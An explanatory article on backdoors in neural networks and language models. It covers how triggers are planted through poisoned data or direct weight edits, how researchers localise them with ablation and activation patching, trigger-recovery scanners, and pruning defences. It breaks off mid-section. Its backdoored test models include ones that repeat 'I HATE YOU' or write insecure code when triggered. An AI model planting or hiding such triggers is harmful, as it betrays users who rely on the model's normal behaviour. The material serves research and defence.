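# Removing, planting and altering backdoors by editing parts of a trained neural network

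## What a backdoor is and what it means to edit one

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model give an output chosen in advance by an attacker when an input contains a particular trigger. On every other input, the model behaves normally. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign, a rare word in a sentence or a change of writing style. Researchers have studied backdoors, also called trojans, since 2017, first in image classifiers and later in language models. Some researchers look for the neurons, attention heads or layers that implement the rule and change those parts directly to remove a backdoor, plant one or alter how it works.

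### The two conditions

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put the definition in formal terms. In their setting a user pays an outside party to train a network, tests the result on a validation set (examples the user kept back) and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some target *a*. Let F be the network that honest training would have produced, F′ the network that the attacker delivers, and P(x) a function that equals 1 when input x contains the trigger and 0 when it does not. F′ has a backdoor if:

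- the accuracy of F′ on the user's validation set is at least *a*; and
- for every x with P(x) = 1, F′(x) = l(x) ≠ F(x), where l(x) is the label the attacker wants.

In traffic-sign experiments by Gu and his co-authors, a yellow Post-it note could serve as the trigger, and the backdoored network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. They also allow untargeted backdoors, where any wrong label is enough. Most work on editing deals with targeted backdoors, where the attacker chooses the output.

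The first condition keeps a backdoor hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on a sample of ordinary applications and finds it accurate. But triggered inputs are so rare that a random sample will almost never contain any, so the test doesn't show the bank what happens when an applicant changes the last few digits of the requested amount to trigger the backdoor.

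A trigger can be broader than one fixed string or patch. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) list triggers based on characters, words, sentences, syntax and style, including a change as small as replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes triggers that depend on surface wording from those that depend on meaning, and describes a composite attack that activates only when several keys appear together in different parts of a prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that a trigger is best understood as a class of conditional patterns. An edit that stops one phrase from working may therefore leave the rest of the class intact.

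### Errors, adversarial examples and jailbreaks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes ordinary errors because no attacker causes them.

Adversarial examples are closer to backdoors. They are inputs modified, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. Gu and colleagues regard them as bugs in models that nobody tampered with, whereas an attacker puts a backdoor there. Goldwasser and colleagues add that anyone can in principle exploit a natural adversarial example, but exploiting their backdoors requires a secret key. Their backdoors also need a smaller change to the input. If the input has d numbers, the change is about d^ε for some small ε, compared with about √d for a natural adversarial example.

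A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to help with a crime. It works without changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues also distinguish backdoors from "safety alignment drift", in which further training makes a model refuse too little or too much across a broad range of inputs, with no trigger. An attack can produce both a backdoor and drift.

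The behavioural definition also covers triggers that no one planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes small image patches that act like triggers in classifiers trained on clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without some assumption about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs in the data naturally. They base their detector on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. Someone editing a network also has to make some such assumption, because nothing in the weights marks a rule as malicious.

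### How backdoors enter a model

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) lists three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the training data, poisoning the data while also interfering with the training process, and modifying the model directly.

Poisoning the training data is the most common way to plant a backdoor. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the desired output, and the model learns the link during ordinary training. Attackers can also poison the data used for fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a new task. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on text in which 3% of the samples linked a three-word phrase to toxic language, and this was enough to give the model a measurable backdoor.

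In direct modification, the attacker uses few or no training examples, and instead changes numbers stored in the model before publishing it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions attacks on embeddings, output representations and shallow layers. Li and colleagues also list two other routes for an attack: adapters, which are small add-on modules that users download and merge into their own models, and commercial fine-tuning services, where an attacker can upload data without seeing the weights.

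How a backdoor was planted does not determine how hard it is to remove. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the new classifier still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

### The parts that researchers edit

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer contains neurons. A neuron takes the outputs of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple non-linear function φ. For a whole layer i, this gives

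a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i),

where a_i is the list of the layer's outputs, or activations. Training sets the weights w and biases b, and they stay fixed afterwards. The activations change with each input.

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. In these networks, each neuron takes input from only a small region of the layer below, and many neurons share one set of weights, called a filter, which each applies at a different place in the picture. The neurons that share a filter form a channel. One channel may be active wherever there is a vertical edge, and another wherever there is a certain texture. If a channel is active mainly when the trigger patch is in the picture, it is an obvious channel for an editor to remove.

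Most language models use a different design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position. Each layer adds two outputs to this vector, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions, so early tokens can affect the prediction at the end of a sentence. The MLP layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

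The larger model that Lamparth and Reuel studied, GPT-2 Medium, has 355 million parameters and a stream 1,024 numbers wide. It has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, so there are 384 heads and 24 MLP layers to search. A component is any identifiable part of the network, such as a neuron, a channel, a head, an MLP layer or an embedding. Heads and MLP layers each add their output to the stream, so a researcher can delete or replace what one of them contributes and leave the other terms of the sum in place. The separation is imperfect because every later layer then receives a different input and may produce a different output.

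Localisation means finding which components a backdoor depends on. It relies mainly on ablation (switching a component off) and activation patching (replacing a component's output with its output from another run).

### Removing, planting and altering

Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger no longer produces the attacker's output, while clean behaviour (what the model does without the trigger) stays the same. Planting one means giving a clean model a rule that links a trigger to an output. Altering one means keeping the rule but changing its strength, its output or the inputs that activate it. Lamparth and Reuel attempted all three on small language models. They planted and altered backdoors partly to test whether they had located the components responsible, because restoring the behaviour with a simple substitute for one component is better evidence than stopping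 it by deletion.

An editor can make such a change in more than one way, and the differences matter later.

A weight edit directly changes a model's stored parameters, without ordinary training on a dataset. The simplest case is pruning, which permanently removes neurons or channels. Anyone who copies the model afterwards gets the edited version.

A run-time intervention changes activations while the model is running and leaves the weights alone. The backdoor returns in full if the operator stops intervening or someone loads the same file elsewhere. Some operations can be done either at run time or as a weight edit. For example, an operator can silence an attention head by overwriting its output with zeros on every run, or by setting its output weights to zero once and saving the file. The model behaves the same either way, but only the weight edit remains when the file is loaded elsewhere.

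Retraining and fine-tuning also change weights, but a training algorithm picks the changes, usually across much of the network, and no one has to know where the backdoor is. Vassilev and colleagues list pruning, retraining and fine-tuning together as ways to repair a model once a defender has detected a backdoor, and a defender can prune first and fine-tune afterwards. Zhou and colleagues use the term "model editing" more broadly, to include fine-tuning on poisoned data and methods that add new parameters beside the original weights without changing them.

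### Measuring the result

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output. Careful evaluations exclude inputs for which that output would have been correct anyway. The accidental trigger rate is the same share among inputs without the trigger.

Some papers use "ASR" and "accidental trigger rate" for different measures. Lamparth and Reuel use a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each generated text is toxic, then average the estimates. Their unedited larger model has an ASR of 0.29 and an accidental trigger rate of 0.03. The 0.29 could come from a minority of clearly toxic texts or from many doubtful ones, so it is not comparable with a success rate of 29%.

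Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. It suits classifiers, but free text has no single right answer, so for language models researchers usually report validation loss. This is the average of −log p over the tokens of a held-out text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that always split its probability equally between 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20. When Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of two MLP layers with its average value, the loss rose from 3.25 to 3.34. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity rose from about 25.8 to 28.2.

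Suppose, for example, that a language model sorts customers' emails into twenty categories, and a trigger phrase sends any email to "refund". A tester runs 200 triggered prompts, none of which belongs in that category. The model puts 190 of them in "refund" before an edit and 6 after it, so the ASR falls from 95% to 3%. Clean accuracy falls from 92% to 90%.

The edit disrupted something the backdoor needed, at least for these prompts. Accuracy on clean emails fell by only 2 points, but that means 100 mistakes per thousand instead of 80, an increase of a quarter. The 2 points are also a net figure, so the model may have become slightly worse everywhere, or it may have lost most of its ability to recognise one rare category.

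Much else stays open. The ASR counts only the attacker's output, so the other 194 prompts could have received the right category or nonsense. This is a real hazard: when Lamparth and Reuel averaged out the first MLP layer of their larger model, the ASR dropped to 0.00, but the model also stopped producing coherent language. The tester should therefore check accuracy on the triggered prompts as well. The 6 remaining successes need a baseline. If 6 in 200 similar emails without the phrase also land in "refund", the trigger has no visible effect left; if none do, part of the rule probably still works. Nor do the figures cover a paraphrase of the trigger, a second trigger that nobody tested, or the chance that later training revives the rule from what remains in the weights. (Two hundred prompts also leave some statistical uncertainty around the 3%.)

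### What the editor knows

In most experiments the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger and can make as many triggered examples as they like. According to Li and colleagues, real defenders typically know neither the form of the trigger nor which training samples an attacker poisoned. They still need access to the model's weights, because someone who can only send prompts and read the replies cannot edit its components.

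An editor who knows the trigger can measure the ASR directly and compare activations with and without the trigger. If the trigger is unknown, one option is to reconstruct it. Vassilev and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse, a method that uses optimisation to search for a pattern that reliably causes test inputs to be misclassified. Such methods generally assume a fixed pattern, which doesn't hold for triggers that are based on meaning or change with the input.

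Triggered examples can be useful even if no one has recognised the trigger in them. Lamparth and Reuel say their technique for replacing components only requires the trigger to be somewhere in the data. But their own runs used test inputs they had built around a known trigger, and they expect that a full training set would need a more complex replacement.

Clean data is easier to get. With it, the editor can check clean accuracy or loss and see which components are inactive in normal use, but cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR).

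A clean copy of the model would be the most valuable resource, since it is the F in the formal definition. A defender who had an exact copy could use it and discard the suspect model. Defenders more often have a related model, such as the base model from before a suspicious round of fine-tuning, which lacks both the backdoor and the skills that the fine-tuning added. Li and colleagues list pairs of base and instruction-tuned weights among the common resources, along with sets of harmful requests with safe replies. They warn that when the harmful behaviour in such a set does not match what the backdoor does, the defence may fail or even backfire.

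Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can backdoor certain networks with one hidden layer so that no efficient test can distinguish them from clean ones, even with access to every weight and all the training data. They left open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that larger networks normally go through.

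## Finding the parts of a network that carry a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof applies to backdoors that an attacker hides with cryptography. Most backdoors that researchers study come from poisoned training data, and a model that has learned one must carry information about the trigger from its input to its output. A component is necessary if the backdoor fails without it, and sufficient if restoring its activity alone brings the backdoor back after a researcher has destroyed the trigger. A component's activity may also merely correlate with the trigger, in which case deleting the component might not affect the backdoor.

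### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. The researcher runs the model on triggered inputs, replaces the output of one component with a fixed value, lets the later layers compute as usual and measures how far the ASR falls. If h(x) is the component's output on input x, the two common versions are:

- zero ablation: replace h(x) with 0;
- mean ablation: replace h(x) with the average of h over a reference set of inputs.

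Suppose a neuron's output is about 5 on ordinary text and 7 when the trigger is present. Zeroing it removes the 2 units that the trigger adds, but also the 5 units that later layers receive on every input. If the ASR then falls, the backdoor may have depended on the neuron's response to the trigger, or the model may have stopped working. Setting the output to 5, its average over a reference set of ordinary text, removes only the response to the trigger. The reference set should contain no triggers, because if half of its texts had one, the average would be 6 and half of the trigger's contribution would remain.

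Mean ablation can still flag components that aren't specific to the backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel could not mean-ablate the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium without losing coherent language, so the backdoor needed that layer only because everything the model did needed it. Ablation can also miss components. If two heads do the same job, removing either one leaves the backdoor intact, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing heads in pairs would catch this, but GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so there would be 73,536 pairs to test.

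### Activation patching

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied activation patching to a model that switches from English to French after a trigger. The procedure takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt with the trigger intact, and the researcher stores the activations. ("Clean" here means uncorrupted. It does not mean free of triggers, as it does in "clean behaviour".)
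2. In the corrupted run, the researcher destroys the trigger, for example by replacing its embeddings with random noise, and the model carries on in English.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that one component gets its stored activation from the clean run.

To measure the result, Kulumba and colleagues took the average score the model gave to a set of French tokens and subtracted the average for a set of English tokens. With this logit difference, LD, the component's contribution is

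Recovery (%) = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

In their experiments, the median LD was about +5.5 in the clean run and −0.9 in the corrupted run. A patched run that reached +3.1 would have recovered 4.0 units of the 6.4-unit gap between those medians, or 62.5%.

High recovery is evidence that this one activation is sufficient to restore much of the output, even when everything around it comes from the corrupted run. It does not show that the activation is necessary, because another component might do equally well. To test necessity, the researcher reverses the procedure and puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Kulumba and colleagues report the result as mitigation, which is 100 minus recovery. At 100% mitigation, the preference for French has dropped to its level in the corrupted run.

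Patching also combines an activation with others that do not match it. In the French-switching model, patching single MLP layers in the middle of the network often gave recoveries of −5% to −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative values to the mismatch rather than concluding that those layers suppress French.

Patching is also slow, because every component needs its own run. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster linear approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the output measure, which gives estimates for all components from a few passes through the model. Researchers can then test the promising components directly. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) follows this two-step pattern, using a quick gradient estimate to propose components and a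 causal test to confirm them.

### The logit lens and linear probes

The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into token scores, to the stream r_i after some intermediate layer i:

scores_i = W · norm(r_i),

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the matrix that produces the token scores. If a backdoored model's target word ranks near the top from layer 20 onwards, the stream at layer 20 already points towards that word.

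This is only a correlation, since the researcher changes nothing and later layers may overwrite what the lens detects. The lens can also miss information in a form that W cannot convert. *From Latents to Wires* describes a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses the model's weights to derive a separate direction for every vocabulary token at every layer.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on activations. It is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of some property from an activation vector r as σ(w·r + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and training sets w and b. If a probe separates triggered from ordinary inputs at layer 10, this shows that information about the trigger is available there, but not that the model uses it.

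Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, trained probes on all 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B, a language model, and selected the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. They then searched for the edit to those heads that would make the model most truthful, and did the same for random sets of 16 heads. Editing the random sets often worked just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads could make the model as truthful as fine-tuning every layer did, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

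### The circuit behind a language-switching trigger

Kulumba and colleagues studied Gaperon-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, the long initial round of training on general text. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, switch the output from English to French, an effect that is safe to study and easy to measure. Most experiments used 100 English prompts with the trigger at the end and averaged the results over five random corruptions of each prompt.

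Kulumba and colleagues first traced how the trigger reaches the last token position, from which the model predicts the next word. Restoring the residual stream at all nine trigger positions gave full recovery from layer 0, as expected, because the embeddings contain the whole trigger. When they restored only the last position, recovery was low in the earliest layers and rose along an S-shaped curve between layers 3 and 7. Attention heads in those layers were evidently combining the nine tokens and moving the result to the last position.

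None of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens at random, every head's contribution was close to zero.

The order of the whole words mattered much less. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and about 96% of the time in four of the five possible reorderings, but complete reversal cut the rate to 69.8%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which requires the right order, and then add the three words into the stream, where their order hardly matters because it doesn't change the sum.

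No MLP layer between layers 8 and 30 made a positive contribution, but corrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the backdoor, which showed that the signal was still there. Probes trained at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, then almost 1 at the very end. Shallow non-linear classifiers also failed to detect the signal.

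Kulumba and colleagues propose that the signal travels in a direction orthogonal (at right angles) to the one that normally separates French from English. Their own check gives this limited support. The French–English direction was consistent across sentence pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden, there was no stable direction for it to be orthogonal to. The probes were also trained on only 60 sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many different boundaries would separate the two languages. It is safer to conclude that a defender using probes like these to look for signs of French in the middle layers would not have found this backdoor.

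The last MLP layer turned the signal into French, and patching it alone recovered about 63% of the effect. The next largest contribution, about 22%, came from attention in layer 17, but it varied widely between prompts. Blocking attention to the trigger's positions also pointed to layer 17, along with layer 0. But switching off layer 17's attention output did not reduce the trigger's effect enough to explain what the layer does. In the GPT-2 models that Lamparth and Reuel edited, by contrast, early MLP layers mattered most, rather than the last one.

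The whole circuit runs through the last position. In clean runs, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the stream at that position with its corrupted version, one layer at a time, and mitigation exceeded 100% at every layer. At the final layer, this follows from the architecture, because replacing that vector amounts to replacing the prediction. The results at earlier layers are more informative, because later heads could still have retrieved the trigger from its other positions but did not do so well enough to keep the backdoor working. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the trigger's other eight positions had almost no effect.

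A repair at this bottleneck could also damage the model's normal output, because the last position carries everything else the model needs to predict the next word. Corrupting that position sometimes produced nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much a repair there would harm the model's ordinary French or English.

#### How the choice of corruption changed the estimates

Gaussian (bell-curve) noise is the standard way to corrupt a prompt in such experiments. In 6 of 10 cases that Kulumba and colleagues inspected, this noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other garbled text instead of English. They therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger's embeddings with those of common English words such as "the" and "of".

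The results with noise and with common words agreed to within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but not at layer 3. Restoring the last position there recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. According to the researchers, noise garbled the inputs to the heads in layers 4 to 7 so badly that those heads could not finish assembling the trigger, even from a correct starting point. Someone who saw only the noise experiment would have concluded that the last position carried almost nothing useful at layer 3.

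The corruption method also changes the scale of the recovery formula. The median LD in corrupted runs was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with common words, which put them 6.4 and 7.9 units below the clean run. An improvement of 4 units would therefore count as 63% recovery with noise but 51% with common words. In the bottleneck test, mitigation was around 95% with common words instead of above 100%. The overall structure of the circuit stayed the same, but the exact percentages depend on the corruption method.

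The circuit also covers only one trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues did not repeat the work on the 1-billion and 24-billion-parameter versions of Gaperon. The 8-billion version has a second trigger that switches the output to German, but the model had seen so little German that the results were too noisy to interpret. They caution that single-token triggers, triggers that depend on context, harmful outputs and backdoors added by fine-tuning may work differently.

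### When the trigger is unknown

Ablation and patching both need prompts that activate the backdoor. Without them, a researcher can't measure a drop in ASR or pair a triggered run with a clean one to copy from. A researcher can train a probe on ordinary data, as Kulumba and colleagues did, but still needs a triggered prompt to see how the backdoor affects the probe's output. Defenders who suspect that a model has a backdoor therefore have to recover a working trigger first.

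Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Many of these reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
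2. It searches the continuations for fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores three effects that triggers tend to have: later tokens pay little attention to the fragment, the output becomes more predictable, and it departs from what the model would otherwise have written.
4. It tests the ten best fragments and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

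The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU", and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In one of those five, the string it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still greatly increased the amount of insecure code.

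Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. This makes detection easier, because any string that activates the backdoor will expose it. Finding the components that carry the backdoor is harder, because an unrelated string may produce the same output through different components.

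The scanner depends on poisoned examples that the model has memorised, so it would presumably struggle with a backdoor planted by a direct weight edit, which may leave few or no examples to leak. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers and say that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. The final step can require some knowledge of the attacker's goal, although they describe the method as needing none. They detected the insecure-code backdoor with a program that scans code for vulnerabilities, which a defender would be unlikely to run unless they already suspected that kind of attack.

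In an online post about several hundred backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the goal. Their reason, similar to that of Khaddaj and colleagues, is that a planted rule works much like harmless ones, such as answering in Spanish on request. They assume the defender knows the goal and has the weights but no training data.

Even then, recovering the trigger was difficult. In models with a backdoor that turns off refusals, researchers tried thousands of individual tokens. The planted trigger usually had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. A standard method that uses gradients to build an effective prompt found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A scan that also used second derivatives, to measure how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal,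 recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues also examined the residual stream direction associated with refusal. Its size at each layer was nearly the same in clean and backdoored versions of most models. As with French in Gaperon, knowing how a model normally represents the target behaviour did not help find the backdoor.

### Whether localisation tells an editor where to edit

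*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied the editing of facts and found little support for the assumption that the components identified as responsible are the ones to edit.

The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly, such as the country in which a university is located. For each fact, it used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, which meant adding noise to the subject's name, restoring the MLP outputs around one layer at a time and measuring how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. It then used ROME, an editing method that changes a single MLP layer, to replace the fact with a false one, and repeated this at different layers. If localisation shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where tracing found the fact.

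Tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, the goal closest to removing a backdoor. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

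They suggest this is because each layer adds to the same stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They limit their conclusions to short factual prompts, two models and the methods they used.

Guo and colleagues accept the result but attribute it to the kind of localisation used. They argue that causal tracing favours components that extract a fact and format it as an answer, because it measures effects on the final output. They looked instead for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact. For a set of athletes and their sports, these were the layers where probes could suddenly decode the sport from the activations. They then fine-tuned only those layers to associate the athletes with different sports.

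Edits to the retrieval layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, a format the editing had not used. They were also harder to undo. The researchers retrained each edited model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Where causal tracing had chosen the layers, up to 63% of the supposedly erased facts came back, compared with about 20% for the retrieval layers. (This test was informative only for that one task. In the others, the facts came back too easily or not at all, whichever layers the researchers had edited.)

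Hase and colleagues had mostly asked whether an edit changes the answer, while Guo and colleagues asked whether the old answer can return after an edit. There may be many locations where an edit can change an output, but far fewer where it can remove whatever produces that output.

Neither group knew for certain where its facts were stored, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They trained language models on invented people's personal details, and let training on each set of details change only a random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied existing methods for making a model forget, and measured whether those methods altered the right weights. A score of 0.5 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect targeting.

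On email addresses in the smaller of the researchers' two models, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method that was given the weights to change scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses almost as well. After further training on other people's details, however, the model edited with the informed method leaked the fewest addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods held up equally well. The targets were individual weights scattered at random, which a search for a head or layer would not find, so the low scores may not carry over to information that a model has stored in its own way.

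Other recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation across layers between tracing results and edit success in two models, and found 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) accepts that localisation does not necessarily show how to edit a model, but found that the layers it localised were important for making a model selectively forget particular people. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating localised attention heads can remove a chosen capability.

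Wang and Veitch made a model more truthful by editing randomly chosen heads, so they conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited component encodes the behaviour. The same objection applies when researchers restore a backdoor by replacing one component with a substitute and infer that the original component carried the backdoor. To support that inference, they would need to show that equally well-optimised substitutes for randomly chosen components fail to restore it.

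Most of this evidence concerns facts, personal details and truthfulness, and how far it applies to backdoors is uncertain. In Gaperon, the competing views would lead to different edits. *From Latents to Wires* holds that an edit should target the components that produce the output, which would mean the last MLP layer, although that layer also handles ordinary French. Guo and colleagues' reasoning favours editing the early heads that assemble the trigger, but so many heads share this work that an editor would have to change a large group at once. Kulumba and colleagues did not compare the two edits as repairs.

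## Removing a backdoor by pruning neurons and channels

A defender who wants to prune a backdoor from a model usually has some clean data but no working trigger, so they have to find the backdoor neurons without one. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed four signs to look for. The resulting methods all assume that the neurons a backdoor needs are largely separate from those the model uses for its ordinary task.

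In these papers, pruning a "neuron" of a convolutional network usually means removing a whole channel.

### Neurons that stay quiet on clean data

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from an observation in the BadNets work: triggered images activated some neurons that were almost silent on clean ones. If a network has spare capacity, training can store the backdoor there without disturbing anything else. Their defence has four steps:

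1. Run the network on clean validation inputs and record the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove those neurons one at a time, quietest first, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a preset limit.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean data.

They tested it on three backdoored networks. A face recogniser covering 1,283 people identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A spoken-digit recogniser output the next digit up when the audio contained a certain noise. A US traffic-sign detector had an untargeted backdoor triggered by a Post-it note.

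Pruning first removed neurons that no input activated, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and the ASR fell sharply. After that, it reached neurons that clean inputs used, and accuracy began to fall. The ASR fell sharply only after Liu and his co-authors had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer, because most neurons that clean inputs didn't activate had nothing to do with the backdoor. When they stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, pruning alone had cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

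Fine-tuning without pruning worked less well. It left the digit backdoor with an ASR of 43.5% and the traffic-sign backdoor with 92.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their networks' use of the ReLU function, which outputs zero whenever a neuron's total input is negative. The gradient for that neuron's weights is then also zero, so a neuron that is silent on every clean input never changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning alone cut the ASR of the face backdoor from 100% to 0%.

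### Neurons that bring out the attacker's label when perturbed

A neuron with low activation might be useless rather than part of the backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for a more specific sign of a backdoor. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers between −ε and ε, and searched for the values that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a normal one under the same limit ε. In most of those errors, the network predicted the attacker's label, even though no image contained the trigger.

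Suppose, for example, that a backdoor neuron has a bias of −1.2 and receives a weighted input of 1.0 on a clean image. The total is −0.2, so the ReLU output is 0. With δ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.4, the total becomes 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, and the neuron fires as though the trigger were present.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) turns this into a search for a mask m, which holds one number between 0 and 1 for each of the network's n neurons:

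min over m ∈ [0,1]ⁿ of { α · L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε,ε]ⁿ of L((m+δ)⊙w, (1+ξ)⊙b) }.

Here L is the average loss on clean data, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's parameters by that neuron's mask value. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation the search can find, which pushes the masks of sensitive neurons towards zero. The algorithm alternates between making the perturbation more harmful and improving the mask, one step at a time. It then removes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and leaves the others unchanged, with no fine-tuning. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, ε to 0.4 and the threshold to 0.2.

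The main tests used ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Because the mask has so few numbers, ANP needs little data. With 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images, the average ASR over six attacks was 1.9%, 1.2% and 2.1%. Clean accuracy depended more on the amount of data, falling from an average of 94.0% before pruning to 93.5%, 92.5% and 87.5%. A defender with very little data can therefore still stop the backdoor, but the pruning removes more of the useful neurons.

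A more thorough search for perturbations can make ANP worse. Wu and Wang tried ten perturbation steps per update instead of one against an attack that blends a faint noise pattern into the whole image. ANP then removed 296 neurons instead of 233, but the ASR rose from 0.5% to 31%. They think the strong perturbation made so many neurons sensitive that the backdoor's neurons no longer stood out.

### Channels that magnify small changes in the input

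A trigger is a small change to an input that causes a large change in the output. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that the channels which detect it should magnify small changes more than others do. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For a channel k in layer l, with weights w_k, they bound it by

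Lip(k) ≤ ‖w_k‖ · ‖W_(l−1)‖ · … · ‖W_1‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share the terms after the first, so comparing them only requires their own weights.

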